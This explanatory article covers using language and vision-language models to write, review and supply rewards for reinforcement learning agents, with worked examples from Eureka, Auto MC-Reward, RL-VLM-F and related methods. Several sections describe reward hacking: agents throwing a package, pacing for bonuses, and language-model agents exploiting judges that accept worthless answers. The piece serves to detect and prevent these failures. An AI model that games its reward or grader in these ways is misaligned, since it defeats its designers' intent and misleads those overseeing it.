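# Using language and vision-language models to check reward functions written by models

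## Why a reward function written by a model needs checking

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated robot arm or a racing game, and at every step a *reward function* gives it a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward. Later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones, so the total for a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is one recorded run of a policy, stored as video, a log of positions and speeds, or both.

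An agent learns what to do only from its reward function. Suppose an engineer wants a humanoid robot to push a package to a marked spot. The simplest reward function gives 1 when the package reaches the spot and 0 otherwise, but a robot that starts by moving at random will almost never get the 1, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add terms for partial progress (hands near the package, package near the spot, torso upright), each with its own weight. Each added term also gives the robot another way to get reward without doing the task. A reward function is *misspecified* when an agent can maximise it through behaviour that does not fit the designer's instruction.

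*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

### From an instruction to reward code

Language models can now do much of this writing. The designer states the task in ordinary language (the *instruction*), and a model (the *generator*) returns *reward code*, a short program that computes the reward from the simulator's variables. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built at Nvidia and three American universities, set the pattern for much of the later work. Its prompt gives GPT-4 the instruction and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the available variables, and tells it to use no others. The prompt includes no worked examples or template. GPT-4 must reply with a Python function that returns the total reward and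 the value of each component.

The instruction for one task is "To make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". The shadow hand is a simulated robot hand with five fingers. In one run, GPT-4's first reward function had a single term, e^(−20d), where d measures the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target. The reward is 1 for a perfect match but falls to about 0.14 at d = 0.1.

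First attempts are often poor, and some do not run at all, so Eureka puts the generator inside a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the same prompt.
2. The system trains a separate policy on each one that runs.
3. A *fitness metric*, a trusted numerical measure that is separate from the reward, scores each policy. For the spinning task it is the number of target orientations the hand reaches in a row.
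4. The best reward function goes back into the prompt with a written summary of how training went.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of it, and the cycle repeats.

A run lasts five rounds and returns the reward function that scored highest across all of them. Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, producing up to 400 candidate reward functions for each task.

The summary in step 4 consists of the numerical values of every reward component and of the fitness metric, recorded at intervals during training. The prompt includes advice that GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping any component that hardly changes, because the agent is not managing to optimise it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the metric, without the component values, the average score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%. With the full loop, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

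### What the fitness metric leaves out

That 83% counts wins on the fitness metric, which is the loop's only measure of what a policy does. Ma and colleagues concede that the metric may not fully match what people want and that many open-ended tasks have no such metric. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which describes a system for training agents in a racing game, starts from the case where no metric exists and adds that designing one is not necessarily easier than designing the reward itself.

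Even where a metric exists, it can be crude. In one of Eureka's benchmark tasks, two hands must hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water from one into the other. The success test checks only that the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so no water has to leave the kettle. Another task asks the hands to pick up an object and put it into a bucket, but the test again measures only distance, so a policy that knocks the object within range also passes.

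Ma and colleagues also ran a small study in which people's preferences differed from the metric. They trained a simulated humanoid to run, once with Eureka's best reward and once with a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's comments on the gait. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the second runner on video, even though it was a little slower and so scored lower on the metric, which measured speed.

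*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports the example that comes up most in this literature. A humanoid trained with Eureka's method was instructed to push a package to its destination while staying in contact with it. The humanoid threw the package instead, and the benchmark's test counted the delivery as a success. The numerical summary could not reveal the problem because a throw and a push can produce similar figures. Lee and colleagues therefore use two separate measures. The *success rate* is the share of runs that pass the benchmark's programmed test, regardless of how the agent completes the task. The *alignment score* is a model's rating, from video, of how well a rollout follows the whole instruction, including how the task should be done.

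### Five levels of evidence

A high success rate is only one kind of evidence about a reward function. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, a review posted in August 2026 as a preprint without peer review, sorts the evidence into five levels. The table gives an example of a fault for each level.

| Level | What the evidence shows | A fault it catches that the level below misses |
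|---|---|---|
| Format validity | The surrounding software can parse the code, and its variable names and data types are correct | The code uses a contact-force variable that this simulator does not have. A casual reader would notice nothing wrong |
| Execution validity | The code returns finite, usable numbers on real simulator states | A term equal to 1/distance parses correctly, then divides by zero when the hand touches the object |
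| Semantic validity | The reward rises when the task is really advancing | A term meant for forward speed reads the wrong axis and pays for sideways motion. It runs without error |
| Behavioural validity | An agent that maximises the reward does what the instruction asks | A bonus for each step towards the goal, with no charge for stepping back, ranks recorded successes above recorded failures. A trained agent paces to and fro to collect it |
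| Structural assurance | Some property of the reward holds by construction or proof | A loophole exists that none of the agents in the tests happened to find |

The worst errors in generated code raise no exception, because the code runs but does not do what it was meant to do. Eureka's appendix contains an example. In the second round of the spinning task, GPT-4 added "a penalty for large angular velocities" to steady the object. The penalty is zero up to a rotation speed of 5, and above that it equals e^(−10(ω−5)), where ω is the speed. It is almost 1 just past the threshold but only about 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, which is the opposite of what the description says. The fitness score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search, so the rise may not be due to the new term, but a loop that selects by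 score will favor the faulty function either way.

The standard example of structural assurance is potential-based shaping, from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that might be higher when the package is closer to its target. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are discounted and added up over a whole run, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, leaving only the first and the last. Moving back and forth therefore earns nothing extra. If the potential is also zero wherever a run ends, the total extra reward depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so the extra reward does not change which policy is best.

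This guarantee covers only the added term. If the original reward already gives full reward for a thrown package, this kind of shaping preserves the mistake. For that reason, *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* treats the levels as complementary evidence and does not assume that passing a higher level implies passing the lower ones. The scheme is a proposal for sorting evidence, without measurements of how many faults each level catches in practice.

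### Where a judge can act

Ordinary software can catch most errors at the first two levels. A compiler finds the missing variable, and a test run finds the division by zero. At the semantic and behavioural levels, someone has to compare the reward, or the behaviour it produces, with the meaning of the instruction. A person can do that for a handful of reward functions but would struggle to do it for 400 per task. The comparison can instead be given to a *judge*, a second model (or the generator again, with a different prompt) that assesses the reward against the instruction. When the evidence is images or video, the judge is a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

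A judge can act at three places. It can read the code before training, which takes only a few model calls. Auto MC-Reward, a 2024 system for Minecraft, does this by having one model write the reward and another examine the code and its task logic. A judge that reads the code has a fair chance of catching the inverted penalty above, since the description and the formula sit side by side.

The second place to check is recorded behaviour. The designer runs the reward code over existing rollouts, some good and some bad, and checks whether it gives higher rewards to the ones the judge rates higher based on the instruction. This requires no new training, but the recordings may not include the trick a future agent will discover.

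Finally, the judge can watch agents that have trained on the reward. This is the only stage at which an optimiser has pursued high scores, so it is where pacing, stalling and throwing appear. It also takes the most computation, because every candidate needs a training run first. Lee and colleagues, who use their judge at this stage, list that computation among their method's limitations and suggest that a model might filter out bad reward functions before training begins.

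### A judge that checks and a judge that supplies the reward

In all three places, the reward code computes the reward and the judge evaluates the code. Much of the research on VLMs in reinforcement learning instead derives the reward from the VLM's judgments. In VLM-RM, the reward at a given moment measures how well the rendered image matches a sentence describing the goal. In RL-VLM-F, a VLM compares two images and picks the one closer to the goal. These choices, called *preference labels*, are used to train a separate reward model that then scores everything the agent does.

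An agent is more likely to exploit a VLM's mistakes when the VLM supplies the reward than when it only checks the reward function. If a VLM that supplies the reward mistakes a gripper hovering in front of a cup for one holding it, training will steer the agent towards hovering. If the VLM only checks the reward function, the same mistake can let a bad one through, but the agent isn't trained on the VLM's judgements, so training doesn't favour images that fool it.

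The separation weakens once a judge's scores decide which reward function is kept. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* replaces the fitness metric with a VLM's preferences among trained policies, and Lee and colleagues keep the candidate that their VLM rates highest. Choosing the highest-rated of many candidates favours those the judge overrates, especially if the generator and judge share a blind spot. This selection still puts much less optimization pressure on the judge than training puts on a reward function. In Lee and colleagues' humanoid experiments, the judge's ratings choose among 40 candidates per run, whereas each agent trains on its reward for ten million steps. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* recommends holding back some tasks or random seeds from the search and testing the winning reward function on those, a precaution already used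 in machine learning when choosing between models.

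## Reading the reward code before training

To check a reward function by reading it, the judge needs the instruction, the reward code and a description of the environment's interface that gives each variable's meaning, unit and axis and states when a run ends. Without that description, the judge cannot determine whether the second coordinate of a position is height or sideways distance, because simulators differ on this.

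The designer then gives the judge specific questions. For the instruction "push the box to the target with both hands", they might be:

- **Does every clause have a term?** A contact term that one hand can satisfy leaves out "both".
- **Are the signs, axes and units right?** A penalty must lower the total, and a limit of 90 means something different in degrees and in radians.
- **Does each formula do what its comment describes?** Eureka's inverted penalty on fast spinning does not.
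- **What happens when the run ends?** If a run stops on success, the agent gives up everything it could have earned afterwards. A generous reward for standing near the target can then make finishing a loss.

The judge replies with a verdict, its reasons and, if the code fails, a criticism that the generator can use to write a new version. Some clauses have no single translation into code. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of "keep the object stable", which could refer to the object's orientation, the contact force, its visible motion or some mixture. A useful review points out that the code implements one of these interpretations, so that the designer can object.

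### The critic in Auto MC-Reward

The Minecraft system mentioned earlier, *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023; published at CVPR 2024), uses GPT-4 in three roles. As designer, GPT-4 writes the reward code, and as critic, it reviews the code up to three times before training. After training, it acts as trajectory analyser, reading logs of failed runs and suggesting what went wrong.

The designer has to write two functions. The sparse one, S, is positive for reaching the goal and negative for a disaster such as dying, while the dense one, D, gives hints along the way. The agent receives

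r = sign(S) + 0.1 × sign(D),

where sign returns 1, 0 or −1. GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to decide how much reaching the goal is worth compared with a hint.

The critic receives the code, the task description, the list of variables and some facts about the game. It checks the format, the formula above and whether the comments match the code, then returns its reasoning, a pass or fail, and a critique. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes this critic as checking task logic too, but the critic is explicitly told in its prompt that it doesn't need to check whether the reward meets the task description.

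Some faults in reward code are tiny. Li and colleagues mention code that used the name "magma" where the game's data use "lava". A condition that checks for "magma" among the visible blocks runs without error but is never true.

Li and colleagues also print a complete exchange for one task, finding a diamond underground without dying. The designer's first draft compared the agent's health with a stored value that did not exist yet. The critic pointed out that this would crash the program, and the designer fixed it. The critic then approved the second draft, which as printed still had two faults. Its last line swapped the weights, so a step towards the diamond earned 1 and reaching it earned only 0.1. The bonus for arrival also required a distance below 1 metre, but the task description counted anything below 2 metres as success, so the agent never gets the bonus if a run ends on success.

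The critic should have caught the swapped weights, because its prompt contained the correct formula. Checking the distance required the task description, which the critic was allowed to ignore.

An agent trained on this draft had a success rate of zero, and one of the two failed runs in the log ended in lava. The analyser recommended avoiding lava. We can't tell from the exchange how much the swapped weights contributed. A finished reward function for the same task includes a lava penalty with a comment about being "close to lava", but the code subtracts a point whenever lava is in view within 64 metres. An agent standing beside lava could stop the penalty by looking away.

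The critic improved results. With the designer alone, agents found diamonds in 35.1% of runs; adding the critic raised this to 40.5%. The designer and analyser together reached 43.1%, and all three roles reached 45.2%. The critic therefore added 5.4 percentage points without the analyser and 2.1 with it, which suggests that the analyser can find some of the same faults from the logs, though only after a training run. The share of faulty code that the critic caught is unknown, because these figures measure only how often agents succeeded. GPT-4 was reviewing its own work, so it may have missed the mistakes it was most likely to make.

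### Revising from training results instead

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used no reviewer in *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*. GPT-4 writes a reward function, the system trains a robot on it, and GPT-4 then receives a report with average speeds and positions, how training progressed, and the success rate over 100 runs. If the success rate is below 95%, GPT-4 revises the code, up to five times. The report contains only numbers, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it misses qualities such as a robot's gait, which later systems try to judge from video.

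Their results give some idea of how much the first draft of a reward function can get wrong. They used nine tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a quadcopter. The first draft led to 100% success on two tasks, 10% on one and 0% on the other six. After revision, success was between 85% and 100% on all nine. Eight of the final rewards matched or beat one written by hand. The ninth, for pushing a ball into a hole, reached 93% success, compared with 95% for the handwritten reward.

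The task that began at 10% success was to make the four-legged robot run straight ahead as fast as possible. GPT-4's first reward had four components, mainly for forward speed and balance. The robot learned to balance but was too slow. GPT-4 gave speed more weight and added a penalty for large actions, and success rose to 90%. It then strengthened the penalties for large actions and for drifting sideways, and success reached 98%.

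Song and colleagues write that the weights in a first draft are usually unreliable. A judge can see the weights, say 0.5 for balance and 1 for speed, but whether they make the robot too cautious depends on how easily that robot falls over.

A careful reader could have questioned the success test, though. As printed, it requires the sideways position to be at most 2 metres, with no absolute value, so a robot could veer any distance in the negative direction and still pass. The surrounding text describes a limit on deviation in general, so the error may be only in the printed formula. Even so, this example is a reason to give the judge the success test along with the reward.

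### How many faults does a reader find?

A proper test of a reviewer would mix reward code containing planted faults with sound code, then count the faults the reviewer catches and its false alarms. Such tests are hard to find for robot or game rewards, so most of the evidence comes from related research.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) documents faults that models introduce without anyone planting them. One generated reward gave 0.02 for every forward step, which added up to 1 over fifty steps. This bonus outweighed the actual task, which the agent completed in only about 5% of runs. Other rewards misused the environment's interface. The researchers found these faults through their own audit and diagnostics recorded during training. The paper is therefore a good guide to what a judge should look for, but it does not estimate how often a judge would succeed.

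Test suites that reward language models for writing correct programs are a different kind of reward code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model tried to detect malicious repairs to real software and was right 55.4% of the time. It also cites a finding that only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones. Neither figure transfers directly to robot rewards. A malicious repair is meant to deceive, so an honest mistake in a reward function may be easier to spot.

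The audit confirms a suspected loophole by running the exploit, not by relying on a model's opinion. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also runs the code before any training. It tests the programs that grade language models' answers by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it misbehaves. A faulty grader might run only the tests the model can see, or accept printed text as proof that a program works.

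A model judge and ordinary software work well together. If the judge flags a possible division by zero in a robot's reward when the hand touches the object, it can write down that state, and the software can evaluate the reward there to check whether the error occurs.

### Throwing against pushing

Some faults show only when the lines are read together. In an invented reward for the box task, a run lasts 100 steps. The robot gets 1 for each step in which the box is at the target, plus 0.2 for each step in which its hands touch the box, and the contact variable does require both hands. The code has terms for delivery and contact, both with the right sign, so a judge going down the list of questions would probably pass it.

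Now compare a robot that throws the box with one that pushes it, adding up the rewards without discounting:

| Behaviour | Steps of contact | Box arrives | Reward at the target | Reward for contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing | 2 | Step 20 | 80 | 0.4 | 80.4 |
| Pushing | 50 | Step 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The throw delivers the box 40 steps earlier, which is worth 40, while the push's 48 extra steps of contact are worth only 9.6.

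Raising the weight on contact can make pushing earn more than throwing, but it can also make resting the hands on the box earn more than both. With a weight of w, pushing earns 40 + 50w and throwing earns 80 + 2w, so pushing earns more when w is above about 0.83. At w = 0.85, pushing earns 82.5 and throwing earns 81.7, but a robot that rests its hands on the box for all 100 steps without moving it earns 85.

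Making one reward depend on the other works better. Suppose the robot gets the reward for arrival only if its hands stayed on the box the whole time the box was moving. With the contact weight back at 0.2, throwing earns 0.4, resting the hands on the box earns 20, and pushing still earns 50.

A language model can do this arithmetic, but only if it compares whole behaviours. The designer should therefore ask it to list the easiest ways to get a high total reward, including ways that violate the instruction, and to calculate the total for each.

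The same exercise reveals a possible problem in one of Li and colleagues' examples, a reward for approaching a cow. Its dense part adds 1 for moving and 1 for getting closer to a cow. Because the agent receives only the sign of the sum, it gets 0.1 for a step towards a cow and also for a step taken with no cow in sight. It gets 1 for reaching a cow. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, wandering indefinitely yields a discounted total of up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the run ends when the agent reaches a cow, the agent would therefore get more reward by continuing to wander. If the run continues, staying near the cow yields about 1 per step, so the reward encourages the intended behaviour. The critic's prompt includes the success criterion but not whether the run ends there, so no critic, however good, could have determined from that prompt whether the reward was flawed.

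### What the code does not contain

By reading the code, a judge can check anything that follows from the instruction, the interface and the code, such as whether a block name is wrong or weights are swapped. It can also work out the total reward for a behaviour when the timing is known. The timing in the box example was made up. For a real robot, it would depend on the weight of the box, the friction of the floor and the strength of the arms.

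The throw's accuracy also matters. If a thrown object reaches the target with probability p and otherwise never gets there, the expected total under the original reward is 80p + 0.4, which is higher than the total for pushing only when p is above 0.62. A judge can work out from the code that a sufficiently accurate throw would earn more reward than pushing, but it takes the simulator to find out whether this robot can throw that accurately.

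A robot may never use a loophole that is within its reach, because training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in language-model agents whose reward is another language model's verdict. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace. For each type of worthless answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the untrained agent produced it by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepted it, and called the product *exposure*. In a made-up example, a type that the agent produces once in 1,000 answers and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 0.0009. Another type, which the agent produces once in 50 answers and the judge accepts 30% of the time, has an exposure of 0.006, so the agent should find it first.

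Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 training runs with seven judges, and agents exploited a flaw in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of the 12, that flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often, so inspecting the judge alone would have pointed to the wrong flaw in the other 6.

Robots explore differently from language models, so the formula may not carry over unchanged, but a judge reading reward code lacks the same information. The code determines how much reward a robot would get for throwing the box towards the target, but someone has to watch a half-trained robot move to find out how often it does this.

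## Asking a vision-language model which image is closer to the goal

A VLM can compare pictures of a half-trained robot with the instruction without reading any reward code. To train an agent this way, a designer has to turn the VLM's judgement into numbers. VLM-RM, the image-matching method mentioned earlier, does this with CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn a sentence and an image into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to produce similar embeddings when a sentence fits an image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

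r(image) = (g · v) / (‖g‖ ‖v‖),

where g is the embedding of the goal sentence and v is the embedding of the image.

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses. One of the researchers judged the recordings. The humanoid succeeded every time on five poses, including kneeling and the splits, and 64% of the time on putting its hands on its hips. It never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. In a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, training worked only after the researchers added realistic textures to the plain drawing.

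Similarity scores like these tend to be noisy. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead asks a VLM which of two images is closer to the goal. This requires a general-purpose VLM that can take in two images at once and describe the difference in words.

### One round of RL-VLM-F

RL-VLM-F, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, trains a policy and a *reward model* side by side. The reward model is a neural network that takes an image and returns a reward. Both start out random, and training then repeats the following cycle:

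1. The agent acts in the simulator and learns from the reward model's current output. The system saves an image of each step.
2. At intervals, the system picks random pairs of saved images. For tasks with a robot arm, it picks 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, up to a limit of 20,000 pairs.
3. The VLM receives each pair together with the goal, such as "to open the drawer". It describes both images and any difference between them in terms of achieving the goal.
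4. A second prompt returns this analysis to the VLM and asks for a label. The label is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the analysis is unsure or finds no difference.
5. The system discards the pairs labelled −1 and trains the reward model on the rest.
6. The system recalculates the reward for every step in the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience that the policy keeps learning from. Without this, the policy would go on learning from the outdated rewards of earlier reward models.

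Both prompts are the same for every task except for the goal. The second prompt contains only text, so the label can't reflect anything the VLM left out of its analysis.

Step 5 relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives images A and B the rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the VLM prefers B is

P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

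The loss for each pair is −ln P, where P is the reward model's predicted probability of the VLM's choice. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this loss.

Suppose the drawer is slightly open in image A and wide open in image B, and the reward model currently gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The predicted probability that the VLM prefers B is about 0.60. If the VLM chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, and training raises r(B) and lowers r(A). If the VLM mistakenly chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.91, and training lowers r(B) and raises r(A). The mistaken choice also changes the rewards more, because the adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the VLM made. This factor is 0.60 for the mistaken choice and 0.40 for the correct one.

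### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. One was balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three were robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. The other three were folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a container of water without spilling too much. Gemini-Pro labelled the images for six tasks. It did poorly on the cloth, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V for that task, with at most 500 queries because of usage limits.

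RL-VLM-F beat CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, on every task. It also beat a reward model trained on scores from 0 to 1 that the VLM gave to single images. On the drawer task, most of those scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to return 0 for every image. A VLM that compares two images can still rank them when both drawers are nearly closed.

In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues replaced the VLM's labels with labels computed from each benchmark's own reward function. The VLM's labels worked as well or better on six of the seven tasks, but worse on cloth folding.

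Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in progress towards the goal. As the difference grew, the VLM was generally right more often and undecided less often. On every task it gave more correct labels than incorrect ones.

Asking for an analysis before the label also helped. When Wang and colleagues used a single prompt that asked for the label straight away, the success rate was lower on three of the four tasks they tried.

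Wang and colleagues got their robot-arm results after making the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object, moving the camera to put the object near the centre, and starting each run with the gripper close to it. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) argue in *GoalLadder* that removing the robot also removes information about progress. An arm reaching for a drawer handle is closer to opening the drawer than one pointing away from it, but the two images look the same if the arm is invisible. The loss matters even more when checking a reward function against an instruction about how to do a task, because the VLM cannot tell whether an invisible robot pushed a box with both hands.

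### A written reward that paid for grasping

On Sweep Into, the cube task, agents trained with the VLM's labels did better than agents trained with labels from the benchmark's own reward function. That function rewards grasping the cube, although the robot can push the cube into the hole without grasping it. Its labels may therefore favour an image in which the gripper holds the cube over one in which the cube is slightly closer to the hole.

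The goal in the VLM's prompt was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which leaves out grasping. The robot was also transparent, so the VLM could hardly have favoured a grasp. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grasping term explains the difference in results. Retraining without the term would test this directly.

This is the closest RL-VLM-F comes to checking a written reward. The comparison drew attention to a term that the instruction didn't call for, but finding it required training runs with both kinds of label, a trusted success test and a person to read the code.

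Other researchers have found similar gaps. In Zakharov and Whiteson's experiments, agents trained on the benchmark's reward for opening a drawer sometimes learned to reach the drawer but not to pull the handle. Agents that learned from a VLM's comparisons did clearly better. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that agents in Minecraft milked a cow in 38% of runs with a detailed handwritten reward and in 95% with a reward learned from a VLM's labels. A gap like this is a good reason to reread the handwritten reward, but that reward may be correct and just hard to learn from.

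Sweep Into also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treated the benchmark's reward function as correct and counted the VLM as wrong whenever it preferred the image with the lower reward. If the reward function overvalues grasping, some of the preferences they counted as wrong were right. A designer auditing reward code could make the same comparison but treat each disagreement as a possible error in either the code or the VLM.

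### How the VLM's mistakes reach the agent

Apart from that comparison, RL-VLM-F has no written reward to audit, and the agent learns from the VLM's wrong labels as well as its correct ones. The Bradley-Terry formula shows which wrong labels do the most damage.

In the drawer example, if the VLM chooses the wide-open drawer in 80% of such comparisons, the loss is lowest when P is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the VLM is right only 60% of the time, the difference shrinks to about 0.41. Opening the drawer earns more reward in both cases, but the signal is weaker in the second.

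If the VLM chooses the wrong image 80% of the time, the difference becomes −1.39 and the agent gets more reward for keeping the drawer nearly closed. Extra labels don't help, because they only make the reward model match the VLM's mistaken preference more closely. A VLM can therefore be right on most pairs and still lead to misleading rewards for one kind of image, such as one where the cube sits in front of the hole but looks as if it is inside.

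Repeating the cycle corrects some errors. If the agent finds an image that the reward model overrates, similar images enter the pool, and the VLM may label them as worse. This works only when the VLM can detect the difference.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the learned reward along expert runs of the robot-arm tasks. The reward rose and fell repeatedly while the task advanced steadily, and on Sweep Into it didn't peak at the point of greatest progress. The agents still learned successful policies. Wang and colleagues suggest examining an agent's behaviour before using the agent where safety matters, since a VLM's biases could pass into the policy.

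Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, reduce the harm that wrong labels can do. Their agent receives a trusted reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the model trained on the VLM's labels supplies only the potential Φ in potential-based shaping, which was introduced in the first section. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(r(s)),

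where the sigmoid function squeezes the learned reward r(s) into the range from 0 to 1. The potential is zero wherever a run ends. Reaching the goal from a state with a potential close to 0.9 therefore still earns at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent always has a reason to finish.

Wrong labels can slow learning, but the shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so Müller and Kudenko can use a small, cheap VLM whose labels are less accurate. If the potential is badly wrong, an agent with limited training time might still fail to find the optimal policy. The method also needs a reliable signal that the goal has been reached, while RL-VLM-F does not.

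### Learning from recordings

RL-VLM-F needs an agent that can practise for thousands of steps, which is slow and risky on a real robot. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fixed set of recordings instead. The VLM labels pairs of images from the recordings, and a reward model trained on these labels assigns a reward to every recorded step. A policy then learns from these steps without any new practice.

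The VLM's labels helped most when the recordings were poor. With recordings of random actions, a policy trained on the labels opened a drawer in 91% of runs, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward and 4% for one that copied the recorded actions. With recordings from an expert, the copying policy succeeded in 100% of runs and the policy trained on the labels in 99%.

Venkataraman and colleagues also used the method on a real robot that helps with dressing, and it outperformed the alternatives they tried. Images suit this task because cloth bends in so many ways that it is not obvious which variables a short program should measure. Learning from recordings may also give the policy less room to exploit the reward model, since training keeps the policy close to actions in the data.

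### Dealing with noisy labels

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) sends some of the doubtful comparisons to people. Its method, PrefVLM, adds up CLIP-type scores over each of two short clips and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. It then checks how well this label agrees with the current reward model by calculating −ln P, where P is the probability that model gives the label. This value is 0.11 when P = 0.9 and 2.30 when P = 0.1. PrefVLM keeps labels with low values and reverses those with very high values. People label a sample of the cases in between, and their answers also help adjust the VLM.

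On five robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM matched or beat earlier methods that learn from human preferences, with as few as half the human labels. But the reward model learns partly from the VLM's labels, so it may repeat a mistake that the VLM makes consistently, and the filter then won't send the pair to a person for review.

GoalLadder, Zakharov and Whiteson's method, compares promising images repeatedly. It keeps up to ten candidate images of the goal and rates them with a version of Elo, the rating system for chess players. If two candidates have ratings a and b, the expected score of the first is

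1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/C)),

where C sets how much a difference in ratings matters. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, on a different scale. One wrong answer from the VLM moves a rating only slightly, and later comparisons can reverse the change. The agent's reward is higher the closer its current image is to the top-rated candidate, measured between embeddings from a network trained on unlabelled images.

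Across seven tasks, GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time on average and RL-VLM-F about 45%, with the same VLM and query rate. Zakharov and Whiteson attribute the difference to RL-VLM-F's need for more labels and its sensitivity to wrong ones. The query rate alone is unlikely to explain the difference. On the robot-arm tasks, both methods made at least five queries every 500 steps, so RL-VLM-F received labels at least as often as in Wang and colleagues' original experiments. However, Zakharov and Whiteson did not hide the robot or make any other changes to help the VLM, so RL-VLM-F's earlier success may have depended partly on the edited images.

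### Ratings instead of pairs

A pairwise label contains little information because it records only which of two images is better. The VLM may also report a difference that isn't there between two equally bad attempts, and if it answers −1, the query is wasted. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) returns to absolute judgements for these reasons. In its method, ERL-VLM, the VLM rates one attempt at a time, shown as a single image or a short sequence, on a scale such as "bad", "average" and "good".

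ERL-VLM beat the other methods on six of seven groups of tasks. The advantage was largest in ALFRED, a simulated household where the agent follows written instructions. The budget there allowed only about 75 queries for each of 20 tasks, and RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. On a real robot arm, a policy trained with the VLM's ratings opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% for a policy that received a reward only for success.

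This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose raw scores did worse than comparisons, but Luu and colleagues adapted their training to ratings. They had noticed that nearly every attempt early in training is bad, so a reward model can match most of the ratings by predicting "bad" every time, much as the raw-score model returned 0 for every drawer. They therefore made sure that each training batch included every rating level, and they used a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They also used few levels. Two worked best for sweeping an object into a hole and three for opening a drawer, while four made the results worse on both tasks.

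### Tasks without a single order of progress

Bradley-Terry rewards assume that images can be ranked from worst to best. Chen and colleagues give a simple example where this fails: an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. If each position must earn more than the one before it, the rewards have to satisfy

r(north) < r(east) < r(south) < r(west) < r(north),

which is impossible. The agent's position cannot show whether it is making progress, because progress depends on where it was before.

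VLM-AR3L therefore uses the same VLM labels to train a second network, which compares two images directly. The agent gets a score of 1 if this network rates the current image as better than the one from 16 steps earlier, −1 if it rates it as worse, and 0 if the comparison is inconclusive. The final reward is the average of this score and a reward like RL-VLM-F's, after both are put on the same scale.

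Chen and colleagues ran both methods with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which labelled between 70% and 91% of test pairs correctly, depending on the task. Both reached 100% success on six control and robot tasks. The methods differed in Minecraft, where tasks take longer and the view changes constantly:

| Minecraft task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Detailed handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
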